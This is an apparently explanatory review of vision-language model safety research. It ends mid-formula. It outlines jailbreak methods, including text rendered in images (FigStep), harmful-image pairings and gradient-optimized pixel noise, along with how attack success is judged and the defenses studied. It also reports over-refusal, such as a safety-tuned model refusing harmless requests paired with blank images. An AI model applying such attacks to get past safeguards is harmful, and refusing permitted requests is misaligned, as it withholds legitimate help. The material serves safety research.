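# Safety fine-tuning and adversarial training of vision-language models

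## How vision-language models are built, trained to refuse and attacked

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and work through problems in diagrams. Developers usually train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon, but VLMs often refuse less reliably when an image comes with the request.

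Safety fine-tuning and adversarial training are both meant to fix this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In safety fine-tuning, developers train the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals or safe answers. In adversarial training, they train it on inputs or internal activations altered to make the current model fail. Filters, by contrast, screen requests and answers without changing the weights. After its weights are changed, a model may start refusing benign requests (over-refusal) or get worse at ordinary tasks. Even if it stops every known attack, it may still fail against an attacker who has studied the defense.

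### From an image to an answer

The VLMs in most safety experiments have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model, called the language backbone, writes the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with one of the simplest designs of this kind.

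Suppose a user sends its successor, LLaVA-1.5, a photograph of a kitchen shelf and asks which bottle holds bleach. The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and produces a 24 by 24 grid of 576 vectors (*Imp*, 2024). The projector converts each vector to the same length as the backbone's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words and pieces of words (tokens). The backbone receives the image vectors and the embedded question as a single sequence and generates the answer one token at a time.

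In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix:

H = W · g(X)

Here X is the image, g the encoder, W the trained matrix and H the resulting sequence of image tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5.

Image tokens enter the backbone where words do, so any tendency it has to refuse must also work on them. An attacker can also adjust an image token in small steps, because it can be any vector that the encoder and projector can produce. This is much harder with text, whose tokens must come from a fixed vocabulary.

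According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the newer Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token and adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the backbone. Researchers classify designs by how early they combine image and text input. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes LLaVA as "late fusion" and Qwen3-VL as "mid-fusion", and reserves "early fusion" for models in which one network handles every kind of input in a shared space from the outset. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), however, puts Qwen3-VL with the late-fusion models.

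### The usual training order

Developers of a LLaVA-type model start from a language model that already follows instructions and, in most cases, refuses harmful requests. They first train only the projector. For the first LLaVA, they did this on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the weights of the encoder and the backbone frozen, or left unchanged. They then do visual instruction tuning, on examples that each consist of an image, a question and an answer. LLaVA's developers used 158,000 of these to update the projector and the backbone together, and kept the encoder frozen.

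The objective in both stages is to make the example answer more probable. For an answer of L tokens, that probability is

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to L

This formula has no term for safety. A model trained on helpful descriptions learns to describe and comply, and this stage can weaken refusals that the backbone learned earlier. The same procedure teaches the model to refuse if some of the answers in the training set are refusals.

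Safety training is an optional last stage. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) lists three common forms for text models, which VLM developers also use. The first is supervised training on harmful instructions paired with safe responses. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts probability toward the answer marked as better. The third is reinforcement learning with a reward for safe behavior. Developers usually mix in ordinary instructions so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

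Current models keep much of this order at a much larger scale. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL's projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts together on roughly two trillion, before moving to supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) also describes a first stage in which the language model stays fixed. LLaVA-1.5, by comparison, was trained on about 1.2 million examples in total. A finding about how visual training affects LLaVA's refusals is therefore a reason to test newer models for the same effect, but it would be risky to assume they share it.

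### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the part under training may change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that for an input x the layer computes

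h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so training begins with the model's behavior unchanged. The rank r is small, so LoRA trains few weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, and at rank 16 LoRA trains 131,072, less than one percent. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀, and the finished model runs as fast as the original. LoRA is still used on VLMs. For example, *Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on visual memory rather than safety, applies it at rank 16 to Qwen3-VL's backbone and keeps the encoder and projector frozen.

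Training few weights does not guarantee a small change in behavior. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5 models visually instruction-tuned on the same data, some with full fine-tuning and some with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights. The LoRA models answered more harmful requests.

### Three families of attack

In the simplest attack, called a typographic attack, the attacker writes the harmful request as text in an image. The best-known version, FigStep, puts a reworded request on a plain white background. The typed prompt that accompanies the image can be harmless. The attacker needs no access to the model beyond the ability to upload an image, but the attack only works if the model can read text in images.

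A second family of attacks pairs the request with a related picture. The attacker may find the picture or generate it with an image model from the request's keywords, and may move part of the request's meaning from the text into the image. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also catalogs variants that use flowcharts or show a dangerous character for the model to play. These attacks are hard to defend against when the picture and the text are each harmless and only their combination is dangerous.

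The remaining family uses optimized pixel noise. The attacker starts from some image x and a question q, and searches for a small change δ that makes a harmful answer y as probable as possible:

maximize log p(y | x + δ, q), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Zong and colleagues, for instance, tested their models with a budget of 16, where pixel values range from 0 to 255. The attacker searches for an effective change by following the model's gradients, usually with projected gradient descent, and the result may look to a person like the original photograph. Some attackers instead target the encoder's output, altering an image until its vectors are close to those of harmful content.

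How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. These categories are less distinct for VLMs than for text models, because a company may keep its backbone secret and still use a public encoder. LLaVA's developers used a public encoder without retraining it, so anyone can compute gradients through that part of the model.

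In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense and optimizes it against the defended model. An attack that reuses noise computed on the undefended model is not adaptive, even if the attacker had access to the defended model's weights.

### Attack success rate and who judges it

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer. Researchers usually decide which answers are harmful in one of three ways. They can use string matching, which means searching for stock refusal phrases and counting every answer without one as a successful attack. They can use a classifier trained to label text safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Or they can give a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 written criteria and have it judge each answer.

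These judges can disagree badly. In the following invented example, a model has answered 100 harmful requests and each judge makes no errors. The classifier flags any harmful text, while the judging model flags only harmful answers that would also be of real use to the person asking.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Successes by string matching | Successes by classifier | Successes by model as judge |
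|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and nothing else | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock apology, then the harmful instructions | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal in unusual words | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant text after a misread image | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful in tone, too vague to use | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Complete harmful answer | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **ASR** | **100** | **35%** | **20%** | **14%** |

The measured attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on the judge. When Zong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 200 unsafe text prompts, the ASR was 26.5% by string matching and 11.0% by Llama Guard. On FigStep images the two judges nearly agreed, at 90.4% and 88.8%. String matching gave the lower figure, 78.3% against 81.2%, on a set of requests with an added instruction to begin the answer agreeably. Classifiers also make plain mistakes. Llama Guard, for example, rated as safe a fake product review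 that a model had written on request. One member of the same team checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts blind and mostly agreed with them, which is reassuring, though the sample was small.

So ASRs from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same judge and the same requests. The row for misread images shows another problem. If training damages a model's ability to interpret images, a classifier will record fewer harmful answers, and the damage will look like an improvement in safety.

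### Recurring test sets

A handful of test sets appear again and again:

- AdvBench holds about 500 harmful instructions in plain text.
- HarmBench is a broader collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defenses, some of them with images.
- FigStep contains 500 harmful questions on ten forbidden topics, drawn as text in images.
- MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful requests with related images, many of them from an image generator.
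- XSTest has 250 safe text prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.
- MOSSBench tests over-refusal with harmless requests and images that contain something superficially alarming.
- MM-Vet measures ordinary ability in open-ended conversation about images, and researchers use it to see what a defense has cost.

### What different kinds of study can answer

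Researchers can put the same harmful questions to a language backbone and to the VLM built from it. This comparison can show that refusals declined during visual training. Because the data and the weights changed together, it cannot show why unless the researchers also hold one of them fixed, for example by freezing the backbone. To study the mechanism, researchers measure whether the internal signal that normally precedes a refusal weakens when the request comes in an image. These measurements are most convincing when the researchers also alter that signal and the answers change with it.

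In a training trial, researchers apply a defense and compare the model with an untreated copy to see whether the training lowers ASR on a particular test. If that test came from the same source as the training data, the model may have learned little more than what such examples look like. Held-out tests address this by using wordings, tasks and attack styles that were absent from training, but their attacks still predate the defense.

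Attacking the finished defense tests how well it withstands a deliberate adversary. One successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Paired benign tests match a harmful request with a harmless one that closely resembles it, to show whether the model distinguishes the two or refuses anything that looks alarming. Reports on deployed systems describe the products people use, but those products combine trained refusals with hidden instructions and external filters, and outsiders can rarely tell which of them stopped a request.

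## Refusals before and after visual training, and with the language model frozen

In 2024, Zong and colleagues tested whether visual training weakens refusals by giving the same text-only requests to three VLMs and their language backbones. The VLMs were two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, built on Vicuna, and MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama-2-7B-Chat. All three VLMs refused less often than their backbones. The ASRs below come from string matching, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

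| Backbone → VLM | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench ASR, with an instruction to begin agreeably | XSTest ASR, unsafe prompts | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 69.4% → 78.3% | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 49.8% → 74.2% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% → 19.0% | 7.5% → 22.5% | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

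The last column changes the interpretation of the XSTest result. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 17 points more of both the unsafe and the safe prompts than Vicuna did. It distinguished between them as well as Vicuna but was more willing to answer both, so some of the apparent loss of safety was a reduction in over-refusal. That can't explain MiniGPT-v2's rise from zero to 19% on AdvBench, where every request is harmful.

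Zong and colleagues suspected the training data, so they ran Llama Guard over LLaVA's training set. It flagged 247 examples, including explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions and prompts written to jailbreak other models. Language models had generated much of the data, and nobody had screened it well enough. After the team removed the flagged examples and retrained, the 7B model's ASR on the unsafe XSTest prompts fell only from 26.5% to 22.5%, still more than twice Vicuna's. The retrained 13B model's ASR on the same prompts was 6.5%, within a point of its backbone's. But when the request included an instruction to begin agreeably, its ASR was still 63.5%, compared with 49.8% for the backbone.

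The cleaning also helps to explain why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. After it, the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on the unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 31.0% to 21.5%, about the same as the fully tuned model's. The team guesses that LoRA learns more readily from a few examples and so picked up more from the harmful ones. That seems plausible, although at 13B the cleaned LoRA model still did somewhat worse on XSTest than the fully tuned one (10.5% against 6.5%, a difference of eight answers out of 200).

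In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed text that Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe and images that a detector flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the remaining data with the LLaVA-1.5 procedure. Despite this filtering, ASR on two sets of harmful text requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, climbing over the course of training in copies of the model saved every 400 steps. The model's other abilities seemed largely unaffected, as its average score on seven text benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math and languages stayed at 51.4%.

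With Vicuna as the backbone, the rate rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%, which does not fit a general increase in willingness to answer. Zong and colleagues found that such refusals dropped from 26% to about 9% for nearly the same pair of models. Differences in how the teams scored refusals may explain the discrepancy. For now, the safest reading is that visual training made these models answer more harmful requests, but it is unclear how much of that change came from a general willingness to answer.

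### Newer models and later fine-tuning

Studies of newer models mostly vary the input to a finished VLM. *SafeMT* (2025) found every model except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision safer on MM-SafetyBench when questions were text-only than when they included images. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.4% for text input and 4.5% for image input on an automated content-safety evaluation, apparently the share of responses that broke its policies. Both results fit the usual view that images weaken refusals.

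*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) compares conversations in which a danger is visible only in the image with versions that describe the same danger in words. By contrast, the stronger models it tested showed more awareness of the risk when they had the image, so the handicap that images imposed on LLaVA does not apply to all VLMs. But none of these three comparisons includes the original backbone, so they cannot show whether visual training made the newer models less likely to refuse.

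Developers who adapt a finished VLM to a new task risk weakening its refusals again. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied an extreme case with Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They used LoRA to train it on 1,500 examples. Each example paired a photograph of a face with a question that invited a racial stereotype and an answer that supplied one. They then asked the model unrelated, ordinary questions, with and without images. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning how harmful or hostile it was, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

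At LoRA rank 128, the average score was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions. At rank 8, it was 39.1 with images but only 1.2 on text, about the same as the untouched model. A developer who tested the rank-8 model on text alone would have found almost nothing wrong. The cause of the gap is unclear. The damaging examples all contained images, so the harm may have stayed close to the format in which the model learned it, but the two test sets also contained different questions. The result is not evidence that ordinary visual instruction tuning has the same effect. The scores measure unprompted bad behavior on harmless questions rather than ASR.

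The researchers also trained on data that was only partly harmful, and they report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 when 10% of it was harmful. They report the same score for rank 8 with fully harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error, and the claim that 10% harmful data is enough to do serious damage needs checking.

Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated area only partly repaired the model. The rank-128 score fell from 70.7 to 40.8, a large improvement but still far above the original model's 1.4.

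Training on harmless data can also cause this kind of erosion. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several text-only cases, including one in which Llama-2-7B-Chat lost some of its safety after training on grade-school math problems. Other work it covers found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most.

### What the before-and-after design cannot separate

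At least three things could explain why a VLM refuses harmful requests less reliably than its language model backbone. Harmful examples in the training data may teach it to comply. Training on harmless examples may overwrite its refusal behavior, an effect called forgetting. Or the VLM may still refuse harmful text, but image tokens may not trigger refusals because the backbone's safety training did not include them.

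The last of these can't explain the text-only results, because that test has no image tokens. Filtering the data is meant to rule out harmful examples as a cause, but it removes only what the classifier detects. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to filter the data and to judge the answers, so any kind of harm it misses would stay in the training set and also go uncounted in the results. Forgetting is still the most likely main cause, given the size of the rise in their experiment and the text-only findings.

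The term "forgetting" covers several different explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists some that researchers have proposed for text models: safety training may affect only the first few words of an answer, depend on a small set of weights, or hold only within a limited region of weight space that further training moves the model out of. None of these involves images. A useful control would train two copies of a backbone on the same questions and answers, one with the images and one with written captions in their place. If both lost their refusals equally, the images would not be the cause.

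Requests with images usually have no baseline from before visual training. Lee and colleagues' VLM had an ASR of 96.2% on three image test sets, but its backbone, Llama-2-7B-Chat, could not process images. The backbone's ASR of 10.4% comes from text tests with different requests, so comparing the two figures mixes the effect of changed weights with the effects of changed input and questions.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the input's form by giving one model the same instruction in several forms. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) did this with harmless instructions and a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained on VLGuard, a set of image-and-text refusals. The model refused 17.6% of the instructions as plain text, 32.6% with a suitable harmless image, and 42.2% with a blank white image. The blank image contained nothing dangerous, so the model must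 have been reacting to the presence of an image. In this case, safety training had taught the model to refuse when given an image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) likewise reports that refusal depends on how an image is attached and on irrelevant properties of the image. Two VLMs can therefore have different refusal rates on an image test even if visual training affected the refusals in their backbones equally.

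### Freezing the language model

If changing the backbone's weights causes forgetting, the obvious remedy is not to change them. Developers freeze the backbone and train only the parts that bring in the image. For text-only requests, this works perfectly and needs no experiment. Write f for the frozen backbone, g for the vision encoder, P for the projector and emb(q) for the embedded question. Without an image, the probability of an answer is

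p(answer | q) = f(answer | emb(q))

and with an image x it is

p(answer | x, q) = f(answer | [P(g(x)); emb(q)])

Only P changes in training, and it does not appear in the first line. Every text-only answer therefore has the same probability as before, refusals included. (A different system prompt or different sampling settings could still change the answers.)

That guarantee does not hold for the second line, because P appears there. Training adjusts P to make the example answers likely. If those examples are all helpful, the projector may learn to produce image tokens that act on the backbone like a hidden instruction to be helpful. The backbone's safety training does not affect what P produces, because that training included no image tokens.

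An experiment on a much larger model shows that this worry is realistic. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion weights. They froze the language model and trained only a projector with 50 million weights. GLM-5.2 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the projector's training examples left the reasoning blank. After this training, the model stopped reasoning when it received an image, although its own weights had not changed. The team had to restore the reasoning with reinforcement learning on math problems rendered as images, again training only the projector.

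GLM-5.2 learned in training both to reason before answering and to refuse. If image tokens can switch off its reasoning, they could probably switch off its refusals too. This is an inference, because the team's benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and BLINK, measure visual ability. The effect on reasoning does show that freezing the weights doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior once an image is present. More hopefully, the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.91 by a late layer, so safety behavior that depends on those later layers might apply to images too.

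Freezing the language model has usually reduced visual ability somewhat. NVIDIA's *NVLM* (2024) compared frozen and unfrozen versions of a model that reads images through cross-attention, which adds layers inside the language model to look up image features. With the language model frozen, text performance did not decline. But on visual tasks, the frozen 72-billion-weight model performed only about as well as the unfrozen 34-billion-weight one. It was slightly better at visual reasoning and worse at tasks that involve reading text in images. The paper also reports that freezing gives poor results in LLaVA-style designs, where a small projector alone has to adapt image features to the language model.

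The GLM-5.2 results suggest that this last point depends on scale. With its projector, the model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of college-level questions with images, compared with 42.3% without the images. On BLINK, which tests basic visual perception, it scored 50.9% with the images and 41.7% without them on single-image tasks, but only 39.6% and 37.8% on tasks with several images. The frozen model could therefore use single images but had little ability to compare them.

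Frozen models are weak at reading text in images, which also complicates safety tests. A frozen model might have a lower ASR on FigStep than an unfrozen one just because it misread more of the images.

Meta's vision models are the best-known example of this adapter design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes cross-attention layers that Meta inserted after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model, which add about 100 billion weights to the largest version. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the later Llama 3.2 vision models use Llama 3.1 as their language model. This design could explain why Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was the only model in *SafeMT* that was not safer on text than with images, but so could its size or safety training, which also differ from those of the other models. Some other designs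 keep the language model frozen throughout, such as the Inner-Adaptor Architecture in *IAA* (2024), but its tests concern visual and language ability. The argument about freezing still lacks a direct comparison of how a frozen and an unfrozen VLM, trained on the same data, respond to the same harmful requests with images.

### Freezing only some layers

The closest result to that measurement comes from freezing only some of the language model's layers. Earlier work on text models had identified layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat as especially important for recognizing harmful requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues froze these layers during visual instruction tuning and trained the others as usual. For comparison, they also trained with only the lower or only the upper layers frozen.

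| Frozen layers | ASR, text requests | ASR, image requests | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on text by 17 points without reducing visual accuracy. Freezing the lower or upper layers did not help, which supports the idea that the location of the frozen weights matters, not just their number. On image requests, however, ASR fell by only about six points, and the model still answered more than nine in ten. With Vicuna as the backbone, the effect was similar but smaller, with ASR falling from 58.7% to 47.6% on text and from 97.3% to 93.7% with images.

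This matches the prediction that freezing the language model's weights protects its behavior on text but does little for inputs with images. The support is limited, because the layers around the frozen ones kept changing and even refusals on text weakened considerably. The baseline also differs from the 54.4% ASR on text that the team reports for the same model elsewhere in the paper, so the rows of this table are best compared only with each other.

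Some researchers look for units finer than layers. *LSSF* (2026), a study of text models, reports that safety depends on a small set of directions in weight space. It also reports that these directions are separate from those used for general ability and that fine-tuning leaves them largely unchanged. If VLMs have such directions too, developers could limit visual training to the others. The study leaves multimodal models to future work, and Lee and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since full visual training changed Llama-2's refusals.

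### Penalties for drifting from the original model

A softer method lets every weight change but makes large departures expensive. The penalty can apply to the weights themselves, by holding the new weights θ within a small distance of the original θ₀. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes this constraint in theory and contrasts it with mixing safety examples into the training data. Alternatively, the penalty can apply to the model's outputs. In that case the loss is

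L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β · KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

L_task is the ordinary training loss, π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the original model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for the answer y differ, and β sets the weight of this term.

The penalty hardly interferes with small adjustments but strongly discourages changes that make a refusal unlikely. In an invented example, the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal word 95% of the time and with something else 5% of the time. If training lowers the 95% to 90%, the divergence over that first word is about 0.02. If training lowers it to 20%, the divergence is about 1.9, roughly ninety times as much.

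According to *LookAhead Tuning* (2025), fine-tuned models tend to lose more safety the further their probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer move from the original model's. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the penalty only to the vocabulary tokens that matter most for safety, leaving the model free to learn its new task. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) instead varies the penalty's weight, β, during training. A separate critic model scores the risk between 0 and 1, and a higher score increases the penalty.

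These studies covered text-only language models, so they give no refusal or accuracy figures for a VLM. Choosing π_ref is also harder for visual training than for text. The original backbone gives sensible probabilities for text, so a penalty on text prompts should help preserve its refusals there. But its output on image tokens from a new projector may be close to meaningless, in which case keeping the VLM close to that output would preserve nothing useful. Developers could instead use the backbone's answer to a written description of the image as the reference. This would at least carry its refusals over from text to images, if the description included whatever made the request dangerous.

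### Merging safety weights back in

Developers can also let visual training do its damage and repair the weights afterwards. The simplest method is a weighted average of two models with the same architecture. Lee, Kim and colleagues took their Llama-2 VLM and made two versions of it. They trained one further on VLGuard, which made it very safe and much less useful, and the other on ordinary conversations about images. Then they combined the two:

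θ_merged = α · θ_safe + (1 − α) · θ_chat

They tried different values of α and preferred 0.4. They repeated the experiment with Vicuna as the backbone.

| Model | ASR, text requests | ASR, image requests | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 VLM | 54.4% | 96.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama-2 VLM, trained on refusals | 0.7% | 0.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama-2 VLM, merged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| Vicuna VLM | 58.7% | 97.3% | 61.1% |
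| Vicuna VLM, trained on refusals | 1.0% | 1.1% | 39.9% |
| Vicuna VLM, merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 49.4% |

With Llama-2, the merged model kept all the safety of one parent and nearly all the ability of the other, which is a surprisingly good result. With Vicuna, the merged model was just as safe but lost about 12 points of accuracy, which is a large loss. Over-refusal fell a great deal, though. The Vicuna VLM trained on refusals refused 92.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the merged model refused 31.1%, not far above the 25.3% of the VLM with no safety training.

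The accuracy figure of 42.3% is an average over three benchmarks. On two of them, the Llama-2 VLM trained on refusals lost only a few points, but on the third, MME, its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score of 2% suggests that the model was refusing to answer or answering in the wrong form, so much of the ability that merging seemed to restore may never have been lost.

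These experiments also do not show that the backbone's original refusals can be recovered. The safe parent had been trained on refusals of requests with images, and the merged model's resistance to such requests came from that training. Merging was a way to keep the benefits of the training with fewer drawbacks.

Averaging the VLM's language weights with those of its original backbone would be a truer test of recovery. Developers could do this easily because the two sets of weights have the same shape. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tested a similar method on text models, adding the original instruction-following model's weights, multiplied by 0.5, to those of a fine-tuned model. The merged model lost more of the new skill than models protected by rival defenses did, apparently because the merge erased what fine-tuning had taught. In a VLM, moving the backbone toward its old weights could also leave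 it mismatched with the projector, which learned to produce image tokens for the changed backbone.

More selective methods try to add back only the part that matters for safety. They first compute a safety vector, the difference in weights between a safe and an unsafe version of the same model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes making the unsafe version by training the safe model on harmful data, or using a copy from before its safety training, which companies often do not publish. *LSSF* keeps only the main directions of the safety vector and uses them to correct the fine-tuned model. *SafeMERGE*'s own method leaves most layers alone and merges only those that fine-tuning has moved furthest from safe behavior.

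Averaging weights does not always preserve what each model had learned, and all of the above assumes that it does. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites work in which common merging methods combined text models that were each safe on their own into badly misaligned ones. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), public model hubs hold tens of thousands of merged models, and merging a new skill into a safe model can, in the worst cases, sharply raise its rate of harmful answers. A developer who merges weights to repair a VLM's refusals therefore has to retest the merged model from scratch, with images as well as text.

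## Measurements inside the model: do images weaken the refusal signal?

A VLM can refuse a harmful request sent as text but answer the same request when an image is attached. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful text requests from the VLSafe dataset, each with a harmless image that the model did not need. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the image attached, 5.5% with a written caption in place of the image, and 1.9% with the text request alone.

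The usual explanation is that the language backbone learned to refuse from text. On this account, including an image shifts the model's internal activations away from those of text inputs and toward those of harmless requests, so the model refuses less often. The VLSafe result supports the first claim, since the model clearly still refused text requests, but it provides little evidence about the others.

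### Measuring the modality gap

Activations are the vectors that a model computes at each layer on the way to an answer. Researchers usually look at the last token of the input, because the answer starts from there. If h(·) is the last-token activation at some layer, the shift that images cause is

m = mean h(request, image) − mean h(request, caption)

Both averages cover the same requests. The length of m is the distance between the two groups, and its direction shows which way images move the model. The captions keep the content roughly the same, so m should mostly reflect the change of format.

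Another way is to compare the image tokens themselves with the text tokens. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) does this with the modality integration rate (MIR), a single number that combines the differences between the two groups' averages and spread at every layer. A higher MIR means a wider gap. In a LoRA-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens were originally more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other.

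In Liu and colleagues' plots of last-token activations from three VLMs, inputs with images also form separate clusters from text-only inputs, even when the image is blank or covered in noise. So the gap is real, at least in LLaVA and related models, but its effect on safety is harder to show. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MIR and the rate of unsafe answers, but across only about five models, which also differed in their training data and design. With five data points, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test. The correlation of 0.93 between MIR after the projector's first training and MIR after visual instruction tuning is a firmer result, and it suggests that the gap appears early and persists.

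### Refusal directions

A refusal direction is a difference between two average activations:

r = mean h(harmful requests, refused) − mean h(harmless requests, answered)

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed the refusal direction r at each layer from text alone and scaled it to length one. The dot product of a new activation with r measures how far the activation leans toward refusal. Earlier work found that suppressing the component along r in text models stops them from refusing, so the direction affects their behavior.

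Two other studies use directions that sound similar but compare different groups. The safety direction in Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, runs from harmful to harmless text:

s = mean h(harmless text) − mean h(harmful text)

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, compare only harmful requests, all with images:

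d = mean h(harmful requests, answered) − mean h(harmful requests, refused)

Movement along s suggests that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, while movement along d could happen even if it still does. The original refusal direction r mixes the two, because the groups used to compute it differ both in content and in how the model responded.

### Do images move activations toward "safe"?

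Zou and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. On text, accuracy in the middle layers was about 90%. When they trained and tested the classifiers on inputs with images, accuracy dropped to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then applied the text-trained classifiers to inputs with images. The classifiers labeled about 95% of the harmless inputs as safe, but they also mislabeled about 70% of the harmful ones as safe.

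The image shift m also aligned more closely with s when the model answered a harmful request (cosine similarity above 0.7) than when it refused one (below 0.2). This is still a correlation, because the team sorted the requests by outcome, and some property of the requests could have affected both the shift and the model's response.

D'Incà and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Gemma3-4B, whose activations leaned toward the textual refusal direction for both safe and unsafe images. But this was not enough to make the model refuse. When asked to caption the images, it refused only 0.1% of the safe ones and 18.2% of the unsafe ones.

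Differences in measurement might explain this. Zou and colleagues subtracted the activation for a matching caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the image activation without subtracting anything. They also tested different models. Still, a shift toward "safe" looks more like a property of particular models than of VLMs in general.

### Removing the shift

If the shift causes the lost refusals, removing it should bring them back. ShiftDC, the correction that Zou and colleagues propose, removes only the part of the shift that lies along s:

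h_new = h(image) − [((h(image) − h(caption)) · s) / ‖s‖²] s

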